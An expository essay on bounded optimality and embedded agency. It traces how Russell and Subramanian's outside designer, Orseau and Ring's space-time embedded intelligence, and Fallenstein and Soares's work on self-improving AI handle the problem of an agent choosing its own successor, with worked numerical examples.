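# The Designer in Bounded Optimality, and Agents That Design Their Successors

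## Programs, machines and agents that are part of their world

Bounded optimality is a standard of rational behaviour for agents with limited time and memory. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and acts. It meets the standard if it runs the best program its machine can run. Bounded optimality responds to the problem that nobody can build a rational agent as classically defined. It also assumes a designer who picks the program from outside. The standard becomes much harder to apply when the designer is itself a program with limited time and memory, choosing the code of its successor.

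### The best move and the best program

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) imagines a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory that plays chess against human grandmasters under tournament rules. In any position some move offers the best expected result, but no program on this computer always finds it in time. A program that looked for the theoretically correct move by following every line of play to its end might need 10⁵⁰ times longer than the rules allow, so it would run out of time and lose the game.

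A best program does exist. Eight megabytes is about 67 million bits, so the memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs. Relatively few of them play legal chess. Among those that do, one or several must have the highest expected score against these opponents under these rules, and any such program is bounded-optimal for the machine. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell 2017) gives the general argument that a machine with finite speed and finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must do as well as or better than all the others. This argument proves that a best program exists but gives no method for finding it.

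The classical standard, perfect rationality, requires the best move in every position and ignores the thinking needed to find it. One can correct this by counting the time and computation that thinking uses, as the statistician I. J. Good did in 1971, and having the agent choose its computations. Before each move, it picks the sequence of calculations that leads to the best move among all the sequences that finish before the deadline. But picking the sequence takes time too, and Russell and Subramanian note that choosing what to calculate is often harder than choosing a move.

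The designer chooses a program once, before the first game, and judges it by its results over all the positions it will meet. In each time step, the machine executes a finite number of instructions and then outputs an action, which may be to do nothing if the program is still busy. The clock keeps running, so all the program's thinking, including any thinking about what to think about, automatically counts against it. Even the best program will sometimes play a poor move or waste effort on a pointless line. Russell and Subramanian defend choosing programs rather than individual actions or computations on practical grounds, since programs produce both and "it is over programs that designers have control".

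The shift can change the answer to a problem as well as its difficulty. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate. If the players can reason without limit and know how many rounds they will play, betrayal is their only equilibrium strategy. In 1985 the game theorist Abraham Neyman showed that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian consider this in effect a bounded optimality result, with memory limited instead of speed.

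### Alexei and Emmy

The chess example treats an agent and its environment as separate, connected by one channel for observations and one for actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), which takes its notion of an agent from Russell and Subramanian, shows that this picture is symmetrical. An agent is a rule that turns the history so far into an action, and an environment is a rule that turns the history so far into an observation, so swapping the two sets of signals turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The environment can change what the agent observes, and so what it does next, but it cannot change the agent's rule, usually called its policy.

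In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent named Alexei who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head the entire game and every other game it might be, so he is uncertain only about which game he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is outside the game, where no move he makes can damage or improve it.

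The mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, an idealised learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist" because it treats itself as outside the world it acts on, much as Descartes separated mind from matter. Because AIXI considers so many environments, no computer can run it, so the worlds it considers do not include any that contain a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that analyses that assume the learner considers the true environment no longer apply once that environment may contain another agent of the same kind.

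Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Which action she takes is a fact about that world, so it is not clear what it means for her to compare the action she will take with the ones she won't. She is smaller than the world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Because she is made of the same material as everything around her, she can reason about herself and improve herself, but other things can also interfere with her. An agent in Emmy's position is called an embedded agent.

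*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole environment as one computation and the agent as a region of it. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which simple rules fix each cell's next colour from the cells immediately around it. Patterns on the grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of cells could in principle be an agent, with some cells for input, some for output and the rest for memory. The paper offers Life as proof that there are worlds which contain their agents and are always larger than them, and does not suggest building an agent there.

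They also prove that if everything that affects the patch's memory over a given number of steps comes in through its input cells, the patch behaves exactly like a policy facing a separate environment. This softens the contrast between Alexei and Emmy, because separation becomes a condition that an embedded agent may or may not satisfy. A chess computer roughly satisfies it as long as nobody opens the case and changes the memory.

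Attempts to make AIXI more like Emmy have had partial success. The most direct one has the agent predict its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict its observations. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this agent can fail in a trivial environment where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. For some sequences of actions, its predictions never settle on that rule. These are worst-case sequences, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one itself. A more elaborate variant, reflective AIXI, avoids the problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it. But it still has unlimited computing power, which leaves open how it would treat its own improvement, a question that is central to a theory of limited designers.

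### Changing oneself and building a successor

Alexei might build a helper inside his game, but he cannot use the controller to rewrite his own brain, so for him the two projects are unrelated. Emmy's program is a pattern in some piece of the world, like the patch of cells in the Game of Life. She can modify herself by writing a new pattern over the old one, or she can write the new pattern into a machine next door and switch the old machine off. In both cases she acts on the world, and afterwards a different program runs, with whatever abilities and aims she managed to give it.

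Demski and Garrabrant conclude that there is "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same. To an embedded agent, its future self is one more part of the environment. We can call the agent that makes the choice the predecessor and whatever results from the choice the successor, whether that is a new system or the same one after a change. In *Tiling agents theory*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also treats the two cases together, defining his subject as the theory of self-modifying agents that build successors very similar to themselves, like the repeating tiles on a floor.

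Building a separate successor is not quite equivalent to rewriting oneself, because an agent can keep working beside a separate successor but not beside one that it wrote over itself. Demski and Garrabrant also acknowledge that an agent constructing a separate system faces more directly the problem of getting its goals into that system at all. In both cases, though, the relation between the two is lopsided. The predecessor decides exactly what the successor will be, but a successor is worth building only if it is more capable, and then the predecessor cannot work out in advance everything it will do. Human parallels include royal succession and founders who try to set up an organisation that will keep its purpose. Reasoning about a successor with this limitation is called Vingean reflection.

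### What a program can prove

One way to trust a program without foreseeing its every move is to prove something about it. Programs are well suited to proof because they are exact objects, so a claim such as "this program never makes an illegal move" is a mathematical claim. If the predecessor is itself a program, it needs a definite system for its proofs.

Logicians call such a system a formal theory. It consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and a set of rules for deriving further sentences, and Smith (2011), in *Gödel Without (Too Many) Tears*, stresses the requirement that a mechanical routine can check whether a given text is a proof or not. Arithmetic gives a short example. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1), and take two axioms for addition: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m). Then

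1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2.

That line is essentially a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. A computer could check each step without understanding what a number is.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its denial, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 1 ≠ 2. In ordinary logic, every sentence can be derived from a contradiction, so a proof in an inconsistent theory is no evidence that its conclusion is true. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness guarantees consistency, because a sentence and its denial cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, a theory whose only axiom is 1 + 1 = 3 is consistent, because nothing in it contradicts the axiom, but it is not sound. An agent that acts on proofs needs its theory to be right about whatever it acts on, and an unsound theory may prove that a successor is safe when it is not.

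No consistent formal theory containing a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. A theory of numbers can express its own consistency because Gödel assigned a number to every sentence and every proof, which turns "there is no proof of 0 = 1" into a claim about numbers.

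Peter Smith's textbook chapter *What Gödel’s Theorems say* notes that a theory's proof of its own consistency would not be reassuring, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. It also notes that a theory that cannot prove itself consistent cannot prove a richer theory consistent. So a program that does all its reasoning in one consistent theory of this kind cannot prove within that theory that a successor's theory is consistent, let alone sound, if the successor uses the same theory or a stronger one. Löb's theorem, a related result, strengthens this limit. But the limit applies only to proofs inside the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many theories can be given a perfectly convincing proof of consistency by other means, which someone outside the program can use.

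### Who chooses the program?

Someone has to choose the chess program from that enormous set. Russell and Subramanian call this person the designer. In their day the designer was a human programmer, who was not bound by the tournament clock or the 8-megabyte memory limit. Suppose instead that a program on the same small computer must choose its own successor, with a time limit of its own and only part of the memory available. Is there still a best choice, and what reason could the program have to trust the successor it chose?

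## What bounded optimality leaves to a designer

A program that must choose its own successor lacks several things that the designer of the chess program had. Russell and Subramanian's formal definition of a bounded-optimal program helps identify them, because each symbol in it stands for something that someone must supply.

### The definitions

Russell and Subramanian model time as a series of steps. They call an agent's policy its agent function, which describes what the agent does at each step but not how it does it.

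An environment E is a set of states with a starting state and two rules. One rule takes the current state and the agent's action and gives the next state. The other takes the current state and gives the agent's observation, which may reveal only part of that state. An agent function and an environment together determine the whole history of states. Russell and Subramanian leave out chance to keep the notation simple, and say that none of their results depends significantly on this.

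The machine M runs a program one step at a time:

M(program, internal state, observation) = (new internal state, action)

Each machine M has a finite language L_M, the set of all programs it can run. Running a program l from L_M on M produces an agent function, and the functions that can be produced this way are the feasible functions of M. Feasibility is stricter than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but it is feasible only if some program on M does so at the right time step. Perfect chess, for example, is computable but not feasible on a personal computer.

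The utility function U assigns a number to each history of states. The value V(l, M, E) is the utility of the history that results when program l runs on machine M in environment E. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will face gives each candidate a probability p(E) and takes the average. The bounded-optimal program is then

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of Σ p(E) V(l, M, E)

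where "argmax" means the program that achieves the highest value, as opposed to the value itself. Perfect rationality has almost the same formula, but there the maximum ranges over all agent functions, feasible or not.

### What the designer holds

Anyone who applies this formula needs five things:

- A machine that stays the same. The environment's rules act on the environment's states, never on M or on the program.
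- The language L_M, which is the full list of candidate programs.
- A probability distribution over the environments that the agent may face.
- A utility function, which Russell and Subramanian describe as "external to the agent and its environment". It defines the designer's problem, and the agent may or may not contain a copy of it.
- The maximisation itself. The formula contains only its result, and no clock runs while the designer looks for it.

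An embedded designer cannot assume any of these, and in one version, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the environment itself computes the agent. But treating the maximisation as if it took no computation is a problem even for a designer whose machine nothing can interfere with.

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz introduced the term "bounded optimality" at a conference in July 1987, in a paper later put online as *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz 2013). He used it to describe a property of a reasoning system rather than an outside designer's choice. The system itself selects, from the methods available to it, the one whose results are worth most after subtracting the value lost to the time the method takes.

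His example is an automated system that monitors an intensive-care patient with breathing trouble. The system has to estimate the probability of a condition before it decides on a costly treatment. It can run a simulation, which becomes very precise given enough time, or reason with a simplified model, which is more precise at first but improves more slowly later. At moderate urgency the simulation is the better choice. If the patient suddenly shows signs of poor oxygenation, delay becomes more harmful and the simplified model is better. In a still more urgent case, such as a sudden fall in blood pressure, a stored default rule that needs almost no computation may be better than both.

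The system makes these choices while it is running, but it relies on people's preparation. A physician had assessed the cost of delay in advance, and the system already had information on how quickly each method tends to improve. Horvitz acknowledges in a footnote that somebody must limit the effort spent on choosing methods, by experience or by rule of thumb, to avoid an infinite regress. Horvitz's web page *Bounded optimality* later moved the calculation to "design time". There, one computes the expected utility of an agent's behaviour over a whole sequence of challenges, such as its lifetime, and asks which parts of the hardware and software a designer is free to change.

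### Designing is work

Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify the best of the 2^(2^26) programs that fit in the chess computer's memory. They instead study a much simpler kind of machine, for which they can find the best program and prove it optimal.

Their example is a mail sorter that reads the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It reads addresses using a set of decision procedures, or rules. Each rule has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. A program is a sequence of rules. When the next letter is about to arrive, the machine receives a signal and acts on the best recommendation it has so far. The designer knows how likely the signal is to come at each moment, but not when it will come.

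Suppose there are three rules. The first has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the second has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and the third has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in a 10-second period. If the machine runs all three in this order, it has nothing to act on during the first 2 seconds. From 2 to 7 seconds it has a recommendation of quality 0.2, and from 7 seconds onwards one of quality 0.5. The third rule would finish after 14 seconds, which is always too late. The value of the program is therefore

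0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

No other program does better, although some do equally well. Dropping the useless third rule leaves the value at 0.25, and so does running the 5-second rule alone.

With three rules, a person can check every program by hand. For larger sets, Russell and Subramanian use dynamic programming, which builds the best long sequences out of the best short ones. They first prove that some optimal sequence always has its rules in increasing order of quality, which reduces the candidates to 2ⁿ for n rules. Their algorithm then fills in a table with the highest value of any sequence that ends with a given rule at a given time. Adding a better rule to the end of a sequence increases its value by the gain in quality times the probability that the new rule finishes before the deadline. In the example, the 2-second rule alone is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the 5-second rule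 adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which again gives a total of 0.25.

For n rules with a total running time of L, the number of steps the algorithm takes grows at most in proportion to n²L. Russell and Subramanian's simulated mail sorter had 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40. There are about 1.1 trillion sequences of these networks in increasing order of quality, while n²L is only about 1.3 million. At the sorter's best speed, around six letters a minute, the optimal sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network. Russell and Subramanian point out that this gain needs no extra computational resources. That is true of the sorter, but finding the sequence still took the computation needed to run the algorithm.

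The designer's work can become much harder. The algorithm is fast only while L is modest, and each additional digit in the running times can make L ten times larger. Rounding the times gives a good approximation with a reasonable amount of computation. But John Binder showed in 1994 that finding the exact optimum requires an exponential number of queries in the worst case, if the only information available about the deadline is its probability at each time queried. These programs also only run rules in sequence, and Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve once the designer considers a larger space of programs.

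A designer can avoid some of this work by buying a faster machine. Russell and Subramanian define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does as well as the best program does on the original machine. They construct a program that meets this standard whatever the deadline turns out to be. It runs, in turn, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. With the three rules above, it does nothing for the first deadline, runs the 2-second rule for the second and again for the third, and then runs the 7-second rule. On a machine four times as fast, it finishes the 7-second rule after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, its recommendation is at least as good as the optimal program's on the original machine. The designer no longer needs to know when deadlines are likely, and the best program for a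 known deadline is easy to find because it is the best single rule that finishes in time.

### Learning what the designer does not know

So far, the designer has known the quality of every rule. Russell and Subramanian also consider a designer who must learn both the rules and their qualities from practice episodes, such as single letters in the mail-sorting case. For each possible running time, a learning algorithm searches for the best rule that takes that long and estimates its quality. The designer then arranges the learned rules in the sequence that is best according to these estimates.

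Suppose each learned rule's quality is within ε of the best possible for its running time, and each estimate is within ε_q of the truth. By their Theorem 7, the resulting program's value is then at most ε + 2ε_q below that of the bounded-optimal program.

The proof compares three programs. The first is the bounded-optimal program. The second replaces each of the first program's rules with the learned rule of the same running time. This loses at most ε, because a program's value is a weighted average of the qualities of its rules. The third is the program that looks best on the estimates, which the designer picks. The estimated value can be at most ε_q too low for the second program and at most ε_q too high for the third, so the third can be worse than the second by at most 2ε_q. The total loss is therefore at most ε + 2ε_q, which is 0.04 if ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01.

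Practice episodes can be unrepresentative, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. Let δ be the chance that a learned rule falls outside its margin, δ_q the chance that an estimate falls outside its margin, and m the number of rules in the optimal program. In the paper, the bound holds with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q). The number of practice episodes needed grows only polynomially as the margins and these chances shrink.

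The theorem helps a designer with imperfect information, because slightly wrong estimates lead to only a slightly worse program. It helps less when the designer is also the agent. Russell and Subramanian note that their learning algorithm is "external to the agent", so mistakes made during learning don't lower the agent's score, and neither does the time spent learning and arranging the rules. The learner also knows the running times and the distribution of deadlines from the start. The bound covers a single act of design and does not account for how errors accumulate when each agent designs the next.

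In his 1997 essay *Rationality and Intelligence*, Russell distinguished offline from online construction. An offline mechanism builds the agent from outside and is not bound by the agent's resource limits, while an online mechanism is part of the agent and must share its time and memory.

### Charging the machine for its own design

A variant of the three-rule example can show how online construction reduces performance. The variant is made up for this report, because Russell and Subramanian do not count design time against the machine. Suppose the machine has no outside designer and needs 3 seconds to work out its best sequence of rules. It cannot run any rule during those seconds, and the deadline may still arrive at any time.

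| Program | Value if design is free | Value after 3 seconds of designing |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 5-second rule | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 7-second rule | 0.21 | 0 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2-second, then 7-second | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 5-second, then 7-second | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| All three in order | 0.25 | 0.10 |

If the machine designs afresh in every episode, it can achieve at most 0.10. It would do better to pick any of the three rules without thinking and use it every time, since even the worst is worth 0.16.

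The machine can also design once and keep the result. Then only the first episode suffers, and the average value over N episodes is

(0.10 + 0.25(N − 1)) / N = 0.25 − 0.15/N.

This is 0.235 over 10 episodes and 0.2485 over 100, so the loss from designing once becomes very small over many episodes. A machine that picks one of the three rules at random and sticks to it gets about 0.207 on average. Designing once is better than this only if the machine will face at least four episodes.

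To use this result, however, the machine would have to know before searching roughly how many episodes lie ahead and how much the search will improve its program. Working that out also takes time, which is the regress that Horvitz's footnote stops with a rule of thumb.

An outside designer with the same information would not choose a program that designs itself. The bounded-optimal program for this machine is still one that starts on the 2-second or the 5-second rule immediately and earns 0.25 from the first episode. To be bounded-optimal here, the machine would need to begin with the program it is searching for. A program that designs itself could be the best choice if the rules or deadlines varied so much between environments that no fixed sequence did well in all of them, but the designer would still have to find that program.

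Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, raised this objection to an earlier version of the idea, a year before Russell and Subramanian's paper appeared. Tash argued that moving the choice from actions to programs only shifts the burden of computation to the designer. Choosing the best program for speed chess can be as intractable as finding the best strategy for it, and the designer doesn't count the time spent choosing when judging the agent. This leaves open how a designer with limited computing power should use it to choose a program.

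One answer would be to build the designer into the agent, as a higher level that decides which computations the lower level should do. Tash discusses an example from a 1967 paper by the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which an agent bets on which of two products of five-digit binary numbers is larger. The agent can multiply or guess. A higher level compares the effort of multiplying with the expected loss from guessing wrong. Hacking recognised that the higher level takes effort too, but suggested that each further level would need less computation, until one could safely ignore the rest. Tash replies that the higher level's procedure already looks more complicated to specify than either multiplying or guessing, and that it is only one of many. Choosing among these procedures is harder still, unless someone first decides which details to leave out.

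Tash concludes that rationality belongs to the relationship between an agent and a designer, and that neither can apply it to itself. We can judge whether a designer used its time well only by treating it as an agent and looking at it from outside. A limited agent can still design well, but any check it makes on its own choice will rest on assumptions it has not checked.

### A standard and not a procedure

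Part of this objection has a good reply. Bounded optimality is a standard for judging programs, and a program can meet it without anyone having searched for the best one. *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014), which uses the idea to explain human behaviour, separates the computation needed to find the optimal program from the computation needed to run it. The scientist does the maximisation, and the computation this takes "is not borne by the agent", which only has to run the program.

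One of their examples is an experiment in which people respond to a tone by speaking and to a visual pattern by pressing a button. Participants earn more money for fast responses but lose some if they respond in the wrong order. The best strategy therefore leaves a short gap between the two responses, and its ideal length depends on how variable a person's timing is. Lewis and colleagues calculate the best strategy for a given model of the mind and compare it with what people do. They assume that participants adapted over thousands of trials, without supposing that anyone searched through all possible strategies. They also say that the maximisation can stand in for biological evolution, cultural evolution or individual learning, and that it shows the most any such process could achieve within the given limits.

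This reply works for anyone who is judging or explaining an agent that already exists. It also partly answers whether a program on a small computer has a best way to choose its successor. We can treat the designing program as an agent whose task is to produce a good successor in the time available. If someone outside fixes the utility function and the probabilities, and nothing interferes with the machine, a best program for this task exists for the same reason that a best chess program does.

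But the designing program cannot use this fact to make its choice. Russell argues that when a system with limited computation cannot calculate what it should do, there is no answer to what it should do. We can only ask which configuration would do best on average. Choosing a successor is also an action by a limited system, so the same reasoning applies. Some designing programs are better than others, but a running program has no procedure for finding out whether it is one of the good ones.

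Russell and Subramanian wanted more than a standard, since one of their main claims is that people can construct provably bounded-optimal programs. In every case they prove, the construction happens outside the agent. Near the end of the paper, they ask what would change if the agent did its own learning. Its learning might affect which episodes it meets later, and little was known about learning under such conditions. If its program were too small, there might be no configuration that stayed the best for long. They write that such an agent would have to plan for a shorter future and "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete".

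## When the designer is itself part of the world

A program that rewrites itself does some of its designer's work. But Russell and Subramanian's definition assumes that an outside designer has already chosen the program that does the rewriting, and that nothing in the world can alter the machine it runs on. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) drops these assumptions in stages to define intelligence for agents that run on the same world they act in.

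### A program that writes its own replacement

Orseau and Ring start by combining bounded optimality with a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg had derived from AIXI. Legg's measure scores an agent by the reward it collects across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Because the measure ignores how much computation an agent needs, AIXI gets the highest score, although a real agent built to this design would compute forever without acting. Orseau and Ring allow their agent only t̃ steps of computation per turn and l̃ bits of memory, which must hold both its code and anything it remembers.

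They write π for the full contents of this memory, a program together with its data. On turn t, the program π_t reads the latest observation and outputs an action and the program π_{t+1} that will run on the next turn. The new program may be an exact copy of the old one, a copy with the observation written into it, or entirely different code. The agent remembers things by writing them into the next program, so it uses the same kind of step to remember a fact as to replace itself. If the program exceeds its time or memory limit, default values replace its output.

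Let h be the history of actions and observations so far. The value of a program is then

V(π_t, h) = Σ π_t(a, π_{t+1} | o) Σ ρ(o′ | h, a) [γ_t u(h′) + V(π_{t+1}, h′)]

The first sum runs over everything the program might output after its latest observation o, and the second over the observations o′ that might follow. The function ρ gives the probability of each observation, u scores the extended history h′ between 0 and 1, and γ_t is the weight of turn t. The final term makes a program's value depend on the value of the program it passes control to.

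The best agent is the initial program, π₁, with the highest value before anything has happened. Orseau and Ring point out that it must be good at choosing both its actions and its future programs. No computer can carry out the maximisation exactly, but a real computer could run the resulting program, which respects the limits on time and memory. At this stage the environment responds only to the agent's actions and cannot read or alter the program.

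### Letting the world rewrite the program, and then run it

In the second stage, the agent's memory becomes part of the world. The program still proposes a successor, but the environment determines what runs on the next turn, and it may leave the proposal unchanged, damage it, upgrade it or replace it. Separate channels for actions and observations are no longer necessary, since the environment can write directly to the agent's memory. Such an agent can predict that people will one day give it new sensors or more efficient code. AIXI cannot make such predictions even in principle, and neither can the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement.

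When the environment can read an agent's program, no agent does best in every environment. Orseau and Ring note that for any agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. A designer therefore needs some view of which environments are likely in order to rank programs.

In this second stage, a device outside the world still computes the program's output, instantly and with unlimited computation. The third stage removes that device, and the environment's own rules run the program, as the rules of the Game of Life run a pattern of cells. The definition no longer includes the time limit t̃, because the world determines how much computation the agent gets.

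*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives an example that shows why it matters where the computation happens. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one, or crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking the box requires a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Whether the agent can win all ten depends on its hardware and on how it does the calculation. If the computation happens outside the world, the definition cannot represent this game, because the computation produces no heat. Orseau and Ring's third stage can represent it, because heat is one more effect of running the program.

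With these changes, the whole definition fits on two lines:

π* = argmax over π₁ in Π(l̃) of V(π₁)

V(π₁ … π_{t−1}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₁ … π_{t−1}) [γ_t u(π₁ … π_t) + V(π₁ … π_t)]

Π(l̃) is the set of programs of at most l̃ bits, and the sum runs over everything the agent's memory might contain on turn t. Instead of actions and observations, the formula now has only a sequence of memory contents, each of which the world produces from the earlier ones. The limit l̃ applies only to the first program, and later ones can be any length.

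Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells that contains a smaller pattern, its "heart". Utility is 1 on every step when the heart exists and 0 otherwise. Travelling patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it. To put numbers on this, suppose that only the next three steps count, and that they count equally. One square might keep its heart with probability 0.5 on each step, which gives it a value of

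(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) / 3 ≈ 0.29.

A second square starts by building a barrier. Its heart has only a 0.4 chance of surviving the first step, but if it does, it is safe from then on. The value of this square is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.4, so it is the better first program. The designer sets the cells once. Everything that happens later, including the construction of the barrier, follows from the rules of the game and the contents of the cells outside.

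### The choice that stays outside

In bounded optimality, the designer has a fixed machine, a list of candidate programs, a probability distribution, a utility function and a maximisation whose computation is not counted. Orseau and Ring's final equation removes only the fixed machine. The candidates are the programs in Π(l̃), where l̃ is, in their words, the number of bits that "we, as programmers, are ready to use". The probabilities are in ρ, the utility function is u, and the computation for the argmax over first programs is still not counted.

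In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser 2013), Orseau explains the idea without equations. He considers a block of memory on a computer in a realistic environment and asks which initial setting of its bits would be best. Answering this requires imagining different contents for the block while the rest of the world stays the same. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who tries different agents in the same problem has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole for the agent, and that making this division is most of the work.

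Orseau and Ring write that "genuine choice is exercised only by those processes" that define the first program before the interaction begins, and they give programmers as an example. The agent's later choices are just the results of the world's computations on the agent's bits. But they add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent ultimately results from the world's initial conditions.

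These remarks are hard to combine. If the programmers belong to the environment, then so does the process by which they write π₁, and the argmax does not describe anything that happens in the world. That process produces some first program, but not necessarily the one with the highest value. Orseau and Ring mention, but don't try to answer, a question that fits this picture better: if some set of bits implements an intelligent agent, which environments are most likely to have generated it?

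Orseau and Ring's treatment of self-reference depends on the same outside position. When an embedded agent calculates the consequences of its actions, the calculation is part of the world and affects it, so a complete calculation would have to account for itself. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by computing the value of each candidate agent and selecting the highest. The selected agent reasons about itself only as much as is best for its environment, which may be not at all.

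This works if the designer calculates the values from outside the world. If the designer is inside, its calculation uses time and energy and may change the values it is comparing. The designer may also know its own code well enough to foresee which successor it will pick. Demski and Garrabrant show how this knowledge can break an ordinary expected-utility calculation. The agent estimates the value of an action from the cases in which it takes that action, but if it is certain that it won't, those cases have probability zero and the formula gives 0/0.

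Demski and Garrabrant therefore describe Orseau and Ring's approach as relying on "a sort of super-intelligent designer" who thinks about reality from outside. Soares makes a related complaint that the designer has to supply a distribution ρ that already expresses its beliefs about the environment, so the definition does little to explain how an embedded agent should form those beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter think the third stage seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a convincing theory of intelligence. These criticisms seem right to me if the equation is meant as a design method, but they don't undermine it as a description of what a designer would like to achieve.

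### From programmers to a self-improving AI

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), take that description and apply it to a different designer. Their argument is short, and it has the following steps:

1. The world runs the agent, so the value of a first program depends on what the world goes on to do with it.
2. People who want to build a generally intelligent AI want the first program with the highest value. This is Orseau and Ring's own claim about their equation.
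3. A self-improving AI that is deciding on its next version is in a similar position. It settles on some code, and the world then runs that code.
4. The same equation therefore describes the AI's goal.
5. The equation treats later versions of the AI as part of the environment. It contains no assumption that they will act well.
6. The AI therefore has to convince itself that they will.

The fifth step marks the difference from AIXI, which assumes that its future versions will choose the actions with the highest expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares see an advantage in dropping this assumption, because an agent that treats its future versions as part of the environment can use the same tools to assess a radical redesign and a decision to leave its code alone. In their model, an action specifies what the agent does externally and what its internal state will be afterwards, so keeping the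 same code is also a choice.

The third step shows that the programmers and the AI have the same kind of goal, but not that they are equally able to reach it. Programmers can spend months on a first program before it starts running, whereas a self-improving AI may have to keep acting while it decides. The AI must also use its own probabilities and utility function, which may differ from the ones its programmers had in mind.

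The sixth step also needs a qualification. An AI needs to be convinced only if it is to have a reason for choosing its successor. It could install one without convincing itself of anything, and it might be lucky.

A formula from the same paper shows what it needs to be convinced of. Suppose the AI takes an action that installs a successor. With some probability, the boundary between agent and environment then breaks down, for instance because something interferes with the successor's hardware. Otherwise the successor makes an observation o and responds with the action π′(o). The expected utility of installing it is

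P(breakdown) × U(breakdown) + Σ P(o) × EU(o, π′(o)).

Suppose a breakdown has probability 0.1 and utility 0.2, and two observations have probability 0.45 each. For either observation, a good response is worth 0.9 and a bad one 0.1. A successor that responds well to both observations is worth 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.405 = 0.83. One that responds well to only one is worth 0.47, and one that responds badly to both is worth 0.11. If leaving the old code in place is worth 0.6, the AI should install the first successor and reject the other two. The probabilities are the same for all three successors, so the decision depends entirely on how the successor will respond. Fallenstein and Soares go on to study an agent that departs from a default action only when it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good, and find that it has trouble approving successors of its own kind.

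### Who chose the designer?

An AI that designs successors can be good or bad at the job. Its program is bounded-optimal for building successors if no other program on the same machine would do better in expectation. But like any limited designer, the AI cannot establish this by checking itself.

So another chooser, such as whoever selected the AI's program, has to make the judgement. If this second chooser also has limited computing power, we can ask whether it chose well, and answering that requires a third. Tash holds that "designer" and "agent" are roles we assign to interpret a system, and that we can draw the line between them in many places. He compares this to John von Neumann's view that physicists can move the line between an observer and the thing observed. Tash thinks a designer's assumptions are safe from further challenge only in the rare cases where choosing between designs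 takes almost no computation. Designing a mail sorter with three rules is such a case, but choosing a successor more capable than its designer is not.

Historically, the chain of designers does end. Human programmers wrote the first AI designer, evolution produced the programmers, and evolution followed from earlier conditions. It is less clear whether any of these can also end the chain of judgements.

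Human programmers are the most promising candidates for the final designer in the chain. They have goals of their own, they can test an AI designer before its decisions matter, and they can reason about it using assumptions that the AI itself cannot justify. But they are also embedded agents with limited time, and they cannot compare all possible AI designers, just as the AI cannot compare all possible successors. Ending the chain with them identifies who chose the AI designer, but does not show that their choice was the best one.

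Evolution works through actual survival and reproduction, so it involves no probability distribution or calculation of expected utility. This avoids the regress but changes the standard. Evolution favoured people who left descendants in past environments, which is at most indirect evidence that they are good at choosing AI designers. Ending the regress at the world's initial conditions is even less justified, because they do not select anything. They explain why a program exists, whether it is good or bad.

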